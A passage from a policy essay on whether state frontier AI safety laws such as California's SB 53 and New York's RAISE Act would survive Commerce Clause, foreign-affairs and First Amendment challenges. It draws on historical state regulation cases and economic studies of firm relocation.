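Even when no federal statute preempts it, a state law must satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause. The most important recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale of pork in the state if farmers kept the breeding pig in a space too small for it to turn around. The rule applies wherever the farm is.

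California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers elsewhere. Those producers estimated that the rule would raise production costs at the farm by 9.2%. Since processors cut up each pig and sell the parts in many states, the producers said nearly every farmer would have to comply. They had also unsuccessfully asked Congress to override state laws like this one.

The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated California and out-of-state farmers alike, a large concession because the doctrine's main purpose is to stop states from favoring their own businesses. They argued instead that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

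All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases behind it were about states using price rules to protect their own merchants. Connecticut, for example, had made beer companies promise to charge no more there than in neighboring states. He added in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere all the time. State income taxes lead some companies to relocate, and environmental rules often determine where they build factories. A California AI law would not be unconstitutional just because it led a developer to leave for Texas.

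The producers' other argument came from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that decision, a court can strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. A challenger must show that the burden is substantial before the court weighs it against the benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, even when packing them elsewhere was more efficient.

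Pike limits how a state can respond to a threat to relocate. California probably could not keep developers from leaving by banning the sale of models trained outside the state.

The justices divided over Pike in an unusual way.

| Question in Ross | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can courts weigh costs and benefits like these? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
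| Did the producers describe a substantial burden? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Should their case continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

The producers lost, although six justices thought courts could weigh the law's burden against its benefits and five thought the burden was substantial. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought the burden was substantial but did not think a court could compare it with the moral benefit of treating pigs better. The outcome might be different for a law whose benefits are easier to compare with its burden.

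The Court left other arguments open too. Gorsuch treated laws that impede interstate transport and communications as a separate matter, remarking that "Pigs are not trucks or trains" (quoted in National Review, 2023). The American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, points to a footnote suggesting that some state laws may exceed a state's territorial limits even if they don't violate the Commerce Clause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh named three other constitutional clauses that challengers might use. Still, the internet law scholar Jeff Kosseff, quoted by the Cato Institute just after the decision, said it had "pretty much eliminated" his optimism about using the doctrine against a patchwork of state internet laws.

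### Models trained in another state

Suppose a developer trains a model in Austin and sells access to it in every state. California then requires the developer to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

California's best argument is that Ross already covers this case. The Austin developer chose to sell in California, as the pork producers did, and must follow the state's rules for sales there, which are the same for developers based in San Francisco. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws discriminate against outsiders. California is in a better position than it was with pork, because most major AI developers operate in the state and its own companies bear much of the cost.

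The burden is also modest. CSIS found that the frontier AI bills that became law mirror what the industry already does. Four justices were not convinced that a 9.2% increase in farm costs was a substantial burden, so a company that already publishes a safety framework will struggle to convince them that having to publish one is.

The Harvard Law Review essay adds that companies can now adapt online services to each state. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online, partly because publishers could not then tell which users were in New York, as they can today. According to Crowell & Moring, a court in Michigan ordered Kalshi, a prediction market company, in 2026 to keep blocking Michigan residents from its sports contracts or pay up to $500,000 a day.

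This argument works well for a rule about what a chatbot tells Californians, but less well for frontier safety laws, whose duties are hard to divide by state. The essay's main evidence that judicial attitudes have changed is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a First Amendment case in which the Court did not decide any question about interstate commerce.

a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes the case against such laws. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an obvious interest. It argues that state proposals impose costs outside the state that substantially outweigh their benefits inside it, and that they leave model developers few options. Gorsuch listed three options for pork producers: comply everywhere, keep a separate supply for California, or withdraw from the state. An AI developer has no practical way to keep a separate supply if the rule affects training.

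But losing that option probably does not invalidate a state law. Gorsuch relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court upheld a law that barred oil producers from running gas stations. Producers could either give up their production or leave Maryland's retail market.

The benefits California claims are easier to challenge. The Pike test weighs local benefits, and most of the people the law protects from a national catastrophe live in other states. Barrett declined to weigh Proposition 12 because she thought its benefits and costs couldn't be compared, but she might let a court weigh California's AI law, since deaths and property damage are easier to compare with compliance costs than the comfort of pigs is. The state would then need evidence that its reporting rules make a catastrophe less likely. But even a tiny reduction in the chance of a disaster that kills thousands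 of Californians could outweigh the cost of reporting.

The strongest objection applies to a company that doesn't sell in California. If a Texas company trains a frontier model and uses it only internally, SB 53, read literally, still requires it to send summaries of its internal risks to California. Proposition 12 was a rule about sales, so Ross, the decision upholding it, offers little support for this requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* describes earlier decisions that barred states from regulating commerce "wholly outside" their borders. Even in Ross, Chief Justice John Roberts was troubled that farmers who did not want to sell in California might still have to comply.

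New York's RAISE Act is safer from legal challenge because it requires some link to the state, but its wording is broad. Once a company offers a model to New Yorkers, it must also report on its internal use of its models, which may happen entirely in Texas. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that some state AI laws may violate the ban on legislating for other states, which it traces to several parts of the Constitution, and uses the RAISE Act as an example.

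Frazier (2026) argues in *The Obstruction Doctrine* that some questions are too important for individual states to resolve, and that a century of Supreme Court decisions rests on a principle that nobody had named. But a trial judge is unlikely to strike down a statute under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has never adopted by name.

A direct conflict between state laws would give challengers a better case. If California required developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data and Texas forbade them to remove any lawful material, no developer could sell the same model in both states. The three frontier laws don't conflict this way. For example, a company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can meet California's 15-day deadline with the same report.

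California would probably win a constitutional challenge to SB 53 from a developer that sells there, wherever it trains its models, but would probably lose to one with no connection to the state. A court could avoid the second result by reading the law to cover only companies with some link to California. Either way, a developer that moved to Texas but kept its California customers would gain little from the challenge.

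### Foreign affairs and national security

The executive order presents state AI laws as a problem for national security and competition with other countries. Challengers could therefore argue that these laws interfere with foreign affairs, which the Constitution leaves mainly to the federal government.

The best precedent for this is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which concerned another California disclosure law. The state required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. The president later made agreements with European governments on how to settle such claims. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with those agreements. A state can therefore lose this kind of case even if its law only requires disclosure and no federal statute forbids it.

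But California had acted on a dispute that American diplomats were negotiating. SB 53 doesn't single out any foreign country or company, and it doesn't require anyone to deal with a foreign government. If its effect on America's competitive position were enough to make it unconstitutional, state taxes on chipmakers and state permits for power plants could be unconstitutional for the same reason.

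The president can't override state AI laws simply by declaring that they harm the national interest. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither a treaty nor a statute gave the president power to override the state's rules.

The argument would be stronger if the president made an agreement with another government about AI. If the two governments promised to keep certain model incidents secret while they investigated, and a state required developers to publish them, developers would face a conflict much like the one in Garamendi. The conflict would still affect only the duty to publish those incidents, and SB 53 already lets developers omit information from their published documents to protect national security.

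### Whether a state can make developers publish safety documents

The frontier laws mainly require companies to write and publish documents, which gives developers a First Amendment argument that pork producers did not have. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* suggests that some state AI laws may violate the First Amendment as well as the dormant Commerce Clause.

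Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. If the state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that it has a compelling reason and could not achieve its aim by interfering less with speech, and it usually loses.

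The precedent that most threatens SB 53 is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because deciding what counts as hate speech is a political judgment and the state was making X explain its judgments in public. California later agreed not to enforce the reporting requirements.

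A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. It objected that the state was making companies give opinions about which content was harmful and then act on those opinions.

A developer could describe SB 53 similarly. Experts disagree about whether, and by how much, current models make a biological attack more likely. A developer that considers the danger negligible must still publish a document about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a justification if it materially changes that document. It might reasonably say that California is forcing it to take part in a public argument on the state's terms.

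California answers that a developer is describing its own product and safety practices. A developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, while X had no laboratory test for whether a post was extremist. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to judge anyone's lawful opinions, and a developer is free to report that it found no serious risk. When the Supreme Court limited Zauderer in a 2018 case about notices at pregnancy centers, it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

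I think California has the better argument for most of the law, though not by a wide margin. Its position is strongest on incident reports, in which a company tells a state office that a particular event happened. Requiring companies to disclose facts such as a model's intended uses should also be safe. The requirements to assess catastrophic risk and to justify changes to a framework are more open to challenge, because a company must explain its judgment about an uncertain future.

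Litigation over California's two climate disclosure laws has raised a similar distinction. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the financial risk law while it considered an appeal, but not the emissions law. The court didn't explain why it treated them differently, so the order is weak evidence. Still, a catastrophic risk assessment looks more like a forecast of climate risk than a count of emissions.

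These Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, so similarly worded laws could survive in one state and fail in another. If California lost, a court could strike down the act's requirement for public risk assessments but keep its incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

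## Earlier state bans and standards, and what became of them

When Congress does nothing, courts usually let a state rule stand. Companies that dislike the rule can obey it, leave, or persuade lawmakers to change it. In nine earlier cases from other industries, a state or city regulated something that federal law left at least partly to it, and the public record shows how companies responded. Five of the cases are about whether a rule lasted, and four are about companies that left.

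Nine hand-picked cases can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. People remember the cases in which a company left the state or Congress stepped in, so rules that everyone obeyed without dispute are probably underrepresented. Bills that never passed are missing, which is a serious gap because a company's threat to leave may have most of its effect before a bill becomes law.

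| Rule | Tied to | Federal position | Threat or warning | Exit | Fate of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's halt on new nuclear plants, 1976 | Location | Federal control of radiation safety | Higher costs, lost jobs | None; utilities stayed | In force |
| Cambridge's limits on recombinant DNA, 1976–77 | Location | Guidelines for federally funded research | Biogen mentioned other sites | A few researchers | Revised, in force |
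| Data-breach notices, California, 2002 | Sales | No general statute | High cost of differing state laws | None known | In force, copied by every state |
| Vermont's labels for genetically engineered food, 2014 | Sales | No labelling statute until 2016 | Higher prices, missing products | Very limited | Displaced by Congress |
| California's vehicle emission standards | Sales | States barred, but California can get a waiver | Fewer cars for sale | No withdrawal from the state | Waivers revoked by Congress in 2025; states sued |
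| New York's caps on card interest, before 1981 | Sales, but escapable by moving | A bank could use its home state's limit | Citibank would move | Card business moved | Loosened by the state |
| New York's BitLicense, 2015 | Sales | No licensing statute | Firms would leave | Several firms stopped serving New York | In force |
| California's permits for testing self-driving cars | Location | Voluntary guidance | Rules would slow innovation | Uber moved 16 cars | In force |
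| Delaware's corporate law before 2025 | Legal home | Mostly left to states | Companies would reincorporate | Tesla and others left | Weakened by the state |

### California's nuclear halt

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have blocked new nuclear plants until a system for disposing of their waste was proven to work. Just before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder laws, one of which made new plants wait for an approved disposal method. Most utilities supported these laws to ward off the proposition, according to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. Voters then rejected Proposition 15 by two to one. The campaign against it had warned of higher costs and job losses, according to Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15*.

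San Diego Gas & Electric soon asked the legislature to exempt Sundesert, a $3 billion plant it wanted to build in the desert near Blythe, from the state's restrictions on new nuclear plants. The state Senate approved the exemption by 21 votes to 10 in January 1978. Hutchison reported at the time, in *California may drop nuclear-power plans*, that an Assembly committee then rejected it by nine votes to four. The company had already spent $100 million on planning, and some angry lawmakers tried to abolish the state energy commission, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). They failed, and the company gave up on Sundesert.

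The halt did not apply to some plants already under way. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) shows that four more reactors opened between 1983 and 1986, two at San Onofre and two at Diablo Canyon. Only Diablo Canyon still operates.

Fifty years later, the halt on new plants remains in force. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, and the condition for lifting it has never been met. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis *AB 2647* (2026), neither the commission nor the federal nuclear regulator has ever found that a proven way to dispose of the waste exists. Federal law required the government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, but the country still has no permanent place to put it, and this federal inaction has kept the state rule in force.

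California lawmakers have tried several times to loosen the state's nuclear moratorium. LegiScan's *CA AB65* (2023) and *CA AB305* (2026) record two bills to amend it, which failed in February 2024 and February 2026. A third bill, AB 2647, originally exempted advanced reactors, which would have effectively ended the moratorium, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). By May, the legislature had amended the bill to require a study instead, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) shows that the law gives the energy commission until January 1, 2028, to assess nuclear power and recommend changes to the moratorium, which stays in place in the meantime.

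California has been more flexible about its existing nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon. The legislature authorized an extension in 2022, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) welcomed federal approval in April 2026 for the plant to keep running. Under state law, its two reactors are now due to close in 2029 and 2030.

Other states have ended similar rules themselves. Five states lifted bans on new reactors in the past decade, while 11 still restrict them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). Legislators changed their minds about nuclear power without any company having to leave or Congress having to act.

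California's halt also survived partly because utilities could not easily leave, since their customers and power lines were in the state. They could still buy into plants elsewhere. *What are Nuclear Electric Costs?*, a page from the California Public Utilities Commission, lists Arizona's Palo Verde plant among those that California utilities partly own. The ban on building reactors in California therefore never stopped Californians from using nuclear power, though this shared ownership doesn't prove that the ban sent any investment to Arizona.

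The halt has lasted fifty years, but it may not have faced a severe test recently. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that no California utility or independent producer had shown any interest in building another expensive reactor. A state can easily keep a ban on something hardly anyone wants to do, but a ban on training large AI models would face much more pressure.

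### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research, which people badly wanted to do there. This research combines genetic material from different organisms, often by putting new genes into bacteria. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976, but they did not bind private companies. Congress debated rules for private research but never passed any.

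Harvard was planning a laboratory for such work in the middle of a crowded city. On July 7, 1976, the City Council voted 5–4 to pause certain experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Science for the People was a left-wing scientists' group that had helped raise the alarm. The council also set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, and the pause was extended for another three months.

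In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council replaced the pause with an ordinance. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted to ban the research, voted for the compromise. The ordinance banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and required the rest of the research to follow the NIH guidelines. It also required laboratories to write a manual of their procedures, and the city created a committee to oversee the work.

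Some researchers did leave. Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert ran gene-cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that Cambridge's rules would slow him down.

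Gilbert was also a founder of Biogen, which in 1980 became the first commercial biotechnology firm to choose a site in Cambridge. Biogen told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference" and that it could go elsewhere in the United States. Such hints were common, but Scheffler's account of Biogen's internal papers shows that the company had good reasons to choose Cambridge. Its American advisers thought the laboratory had to be close to Harvard or MIT. The company had found no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns about the work. A Biogen executive preferred Cambridge because the political battle there was over, while nobody knew what the surrounding cities would do.

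The Genetics Institute, another young company, ran into opposition in 1981 when it tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules for such laboratories. About 200 residents came to a meeting to question the company. Officials refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company gave up on the site. It opened in Boston after another fight with the neighbors, then settled in Cambridge in 1982.

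By 1979 the committee overseeing the Cambridge ordinance had lost so many members that it could not enforce the rules, which a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed. Biogen helped the city revive them. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to reapply for permission every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. The city agreed to annual inspections instead. In April 1981 the council passed the new version 8–1 and required companies to share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Vellucci cast the only vote against it.

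Boston's suburbs and neighboring cities later copied Cambridge's ordinance. Ninety communities in the area had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, and the local industry association promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. Lenders and landlords asked the city for proof that it had approved a company, because a laboratory that neighbors could shut down was a poor investment. The version in *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (Cambridge Public Health Department, 2022) keeps the last federal guidelines in force in the city if the NIH abolishes them.

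Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the country's most restrictive biosafety ordinance anchored the biotech industry in Cambridge. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and would probably have moved there even if the rules had been looser. But the case does show that a strict rule need not drive an industry away if the rule is predictable and the people the industry needs live nearby.

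California's early biotechnology firms behaved more as the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. Both could avoid a city's rules without moving far from their scientists. But when Emeryville passed rules of its own, Cetus stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them.

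### Uber moves its cars to Arizona

Leaving was far easier for Uber because the cars it was testing could be trucked to another state. In December 2016 the company began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state permit that other companies had obtained. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel, and complained that complicated rules slow innovation. California canceled the registrations of its 16 cars a week later. The next day Uber sent them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey promised "open arms and wide open roads".

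The permit requirement applied only in California, so Uber could escape it completely, and at almost no cost, by moving its cars. California kept the requirement anyway. Twenty companies already had permits, and the state lost very little when one small fleet left. In January 2017 Assemblymember Phil Ting introduced a bill to penalize companies that tested without a permit. That March, Uber obtained a California permit for two cars but kept its larger operation in Arizona.

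In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's tests, and Uber shut down its Arizona program two months later. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that the state's weak oversight of testing had contributed to the crash. California kept its permit system and extended it that year to cars with no driver.

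Uber's move shows the limit of a local ban as a safety measure. California's rule remained in force, but the testing continued in another state, where it led to a death. A California ban on large training runs could fail in the same way, remaining in force while the runs move to another state.

### Rules that companies can't escape by moving

Rules tied to sales have fared differently. California's breach-notice law, passed in 2002, required companies, including those based elsewhere, to tell residents when someone had obtained their personal data.

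California's breach notice law became famous in 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, admitted selling personal data to criminals. It first notified only the Californians affected, because only California required it to. Officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, and ChoicePoint notified people across the country. The breach affected 163,000 people, and 22 states passed notice laws that year, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). A company can easily limit its letters to customers in one state, so cost alone would not have spread the rule. It spread because voters elsewhere could see that they were getting less than Californians.

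Alabama was the last state to pass a breach notification law, in 2018. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, describes the state laws as, in effect, a nationwide rule with variations. Some still differ on basic matters, such as whether they cover paper records. South Dakota's 2018 law is typically broad. According to the National Law Review, it covers any business that operates in the state and holds protected information about its residents.

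Companies asked for a single federal law instead, but Congress never passed a general one. A draft House bill in 2018 would have overridden the state notice laws, according to Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*. The SECURE Data Act, a 2026 federal privacy bill, is worded very broadly and would displace any state provision that "relates to" its own, according to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*. Even so, Alston & Bird's *One Federal Privacy Bill to Rule Them All* suggests that companies would still have to follow state breach-notice laws.

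Vermont's food-labelling law, which Governor Peter Shumlin signed in May 2014, did not survive. Starting July 1, 2016, it required labels on many foods made with genetically engineered ingredients. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, sued and warned that different labels in different states would raise prices, but in 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law.

Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population, so food companies could have left without losing many customers. Coca-Cola warned that some slower-selling products might be temporarily unavailable there. But Campbell Soup and General Mills said they would label their products nationwide, because a separate supply for one small state was impractical. Vermont's rule spread because adding a label costs much less than sorting packages by state, although Bradford's theory holds that strict rules spread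 from large markets.

Companies that could not escape Vermont's rule by moving went to Congress. In March 2016 the Senate rejected a bill that would have overridden state labelling laws and made federal labelling voluntary. In July Congress passed a compromise that overrode the state laws but required disclosure nationwide, and let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package. President Barack Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. Vermont stopped enforcing its rule, and companies did not have to comply with the federal one until 2022. The federal standard was weaker than Vermont's but stricter than the industry had wanted, because the bill would not otherwise have had enough votes in the Senate.

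California's vehicle standards have lasted much longer, though with federal permission. California adopted the country's first exhaust standards in 1966. The next year Congress barred states from setting standards for new cars, but allowed California to seek a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant one unless it finds specific faults in the state's rules, and since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, which are easier to meet than fifty.

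California's emissions waivers depend heavily on who is president. The EPA refused one for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew a later one in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Carmakers kept selling in California throughout. Some, including Ford and Honda, agreed to follow a version of the state's standards while the Trump administration was trying to end them.

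California's newest car rule required electric and other zero-emission vehicles to make up a growing share of sales, reaching 100% in 2035. About a dozen states adopted it. Carmakers said they could not meet the targets and would have to sell fewer gasoline cars to comply. After the EPA granted a waiver in December 2024, Congress canceled it and two waivers for truck rules, using a law that lets it revoke recent federal regulations by simple majority. The Senate voted 51–44 to cancel the car rule's waiver in May 2025, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

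California and ten other states sued that day. They argued that a waiver is not a regulation, so Congress had used the wrong procedure. The Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had taken the same view. Newsom also ordered state officials to start work on new standards. But the law Congress used bars the EPA from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so a president who supports the waivers may not be able to restore them alone.

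The frontier AI laws are less exposed to this kind of vote because they don't depend on a waiver from a federal agency, which Congress could cancel. To override them, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Opponents of Vermont's law got those votes only by accepting a national disclosure requirement.

### Cryptocurrency firms leave New York

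Some companies have avoided a state's rules on products sold there by withdrawing their product. In June 2015, New York's financial regulator created the BitLicense, which most businesses needed to hold or exchange cryptocurrency for New Yorkers. Applying cost $5,000, and complying with the rules on capital, security and record-keeping cost far more. Companies had until August to apply or stop serving the state.

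Kraken, Bitfinex, ShapeShift and several other firms stopped serving New York. Kraken was based in San Francisco, so it withdrew its service rather than relocating, although the episode is often called an exodus. Kraken said a license would cost more than the New York market was worth to it. Larger firms stayed, including Circle, which received the first license in September 2015, and Coinbase, which received one in 2017.

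New York kept its cryptocurrency licensing rule. In 2020 the regulator added a conditional license that lets a new firm start by working with a licensed one, and in 2022 the legislature let the regulator charge cryptocurrency firms for supervising them. Louisiana and California later passed licensing laws. The withdrawals hurt New Yorkers who wanted more choice, but they also meant that the companies with the strongest objections had left the state, while those that had paid for a license had less reason to want the rule abolished.

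A frontier developer has less reason to withdraw than Kraken had when it left New York over the BitLicense in 2015. The firms that left then were mostly small, but the AI laws apply mainly to large developers, which would lose far more revenue by leaving New York or California.

### When moving changes which law applies

Citibank escaped a New York rule on sales without losing its customers there. At the end of the 1970s, the state limited credit card interest to 18% on the first $500 of debt and 12% above that. Market interest rates were heading toward 20%, so the bank was losing money on its cards. It warned New York that it would move the card business.

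A Supreme Court decision had made that threat much more useful. Federal banking law let a national bank charge the interest allowed in the state where it was located. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Court held that a Nebraska bank could charge Minnesotans more than Minnesota permitted, as long as it stayed within Nebraska's limit. A state could no longer protect its residents from high rates charged by a national bank in another state.

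South Dakota abolished its interest cap in 1980 and passed a law inviting Citibank to open a bank there. New York removed most of its limits at the end of that year, leaving a ceiling of 25%, but Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981. Delaware passed a similar law in 1981 and attracted other New York banks. Many states then loosened their caps, since keeping them would have restrained only their own banks.

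This is the race to the bottom almost exactly as theorists describe it, and a federal statute made it possible. Without that statute, New York's cap would have applied to loans to New Yorkers wherever Citibank had its offices, and the bank would have gained nothing by moving. The same could happen in AI if Congress let a developer operate nationwide under the safety law of its home state. Moving from San Francisco to Austin would then free a developer from California's rules, even for models it sold to Californians.

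In corporate law, the state that charters a company has long set the rules between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company does business, so a company can change those rules at modest cost by reincorporating in another state. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk urged companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its legal home to Texas. SpaceX had already left Delaware, Dropbox chose Nevada, and reports in early 2025 suggested that Meta was considering leaving too.

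Delaware gave in quickly. In March 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a law that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder and narrowed their right to inspect company records. Fees and taxes from chartering companies supply roughly a quarter of the state's revenue, so even a few departures by well-known companies were alarming. Even after the law passed, the investment firm a16z announced a move to Nevada that July, and Coinbase announced one to Texas in November.

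Delaware's law protected shareholders rather than restricting a dangerous activity, so its experience is better evidence about how legislators respond to departures than about safety rules. The legislature acted after only a small fraction of the state's companies had left, because the rest could easily follow.

### When departures matter and when Congress does

Company departures led to changes in the law in New York's interest-rate case and in Delaware. In both, moving freed the company from the rule and cost much less than staying. Uber's move also met those two conditions, but California kept its rule. For a departure to change the law, the state must also be hurt by losing the company. Delaware's budget depended on its charters, and New York stood to lose a large employer, but California had plenty of other companies testing self-driving cars.

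Congress ended Vermont's labelling rule and revoked the waivers for California's newest vehicle standards, while Delaware weakened its law because companies were leaving. New York gave up its interest caps because of a departure that federal law had made worthwhile. Federal action therefore explains two cases, departure explains one, and the two together explain another. That difference is too small to prove a general rule, especially while the states are contesting the vote on California's waivers. More tellingly, no safety rule among the nine ended simply because companies left.

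Companies couldn't escape the two rules that Congress overrode by moving to another state. That probably helps explain the overrides, since a company that can easily leave a state has less need to spend years lobbying Congress. Developers mostly can't escape the frontier AI laws by moving either, so those who want to be rid of them have good reason to concentrate on Congress.

State frontier AI laws are most similar in content to breach-notification laws. Both require disclosure, cost little to follow, and apply to companies based in other states. But by 2015, 47 states had breach-notification laws, and all of them stood to lose those laws if Congress imposed a single national rule. Only three states have frontier AI laws, so their position is closer to Vermont's in 2016, when Congress overrode its GMO labeling law.

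## What statistical studies show about regulation and where firms locate

The nine cases don't show how often regulation drives companies away. Economists have tried to measure this with records on thousands of factories. Most of their work concerns air pollution, because since the 1970s federal law has put some American counties under much stricter rules than others. The better studies find that strict rules slow the growth of heavily polluting factories and send some new ones elsewhere, but they find little sign of harm to whole state economies.

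The methods used in the factory studies don't work for AI developers, because there are too few developers and the safety laws that apply to them are too recent. The factory studies are still the best measurements available, so it matters how far their findings apply to a company whose main assets are researchers and computers.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing the number of companies in strict and lax states does not by itself show how regulation affects where firms locate. California has many strict rules and many technology companies, but this does not mean the rules attracted the companies. Where firms locate can also affect regulation. If a state has many factories that pollute the air, its voters may demand strict rules in response.

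Early studies relied on comparisons like these. *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2013) quotes a 1995 review that found their estimates of the effect on plant location "small, statistically insignificant, or not robust". Millimet gives two reasons to distrust these estimates. Strictness is hard to measure because it depends on enforcement as well as the text of the law, and a poor measure can hide a real effect. Places also differ in ways that researchers can't observe.

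Since the late 1990s economists have mostly used panel data, which follow the same plants or places over several years. This helps them separate the effects of regulation from permanent local advantages such as a good harbor, which may explain why a county has factories but not why they stopped growing when the rules changed. Federal air rules also vary by county, so researchers can compare counties with strict and lax rules within one state, under the same state taxes and labor laws.

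The invented figures below show the change in jobs over five years in two counties. Only polluting plants have to follow the air rules.

| | Polluting plants | Clean plants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with strict rules | −10% | −6% | −4 points |
| County with lax rules | −1% | −2% | +1 point |

Polluting plants fell four points behind their clean neighbors in the strict county and got one point ahead of them in the lax one, so the estimated effect of the rules is a loss of five points. The nine-point gap between polluting plants in the two counties overstates the effect, since clean plants also did worse in the strict county, perhaps because a recession hit it harder.

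### Factory jobs under the Clean Air Act

Greenstone (2002) made this kind of comparison for the whole country in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for four pollutants: carbon monoxide, ozone, sulfur dioxide and particulates. In a county that failed the limit for a pollutant, plants that emitted it had to install state-of-the-art controls whenever they made a large investment. From 1977 they also had to offset any new emissions with cuts from another source in the county. Polluters elsewhere could use cheaper equipment, and plants that did not emit the pollutant were exempt everywhere.

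Greenstone matched the status of 3,070 counties with 1.75 million plant observations from five manufacturing censuses between 1967 and 1987. Because counties moved in and out of the strict category, he could compare a plant's growth under strict rules with its growth under looser ones. He could also compare it with the growth of clean plants in the same county. The federal government set the limits, and wind often carried pollution in from hundreds of miles away, so a county's status depended less on local politics than a state's own law would.

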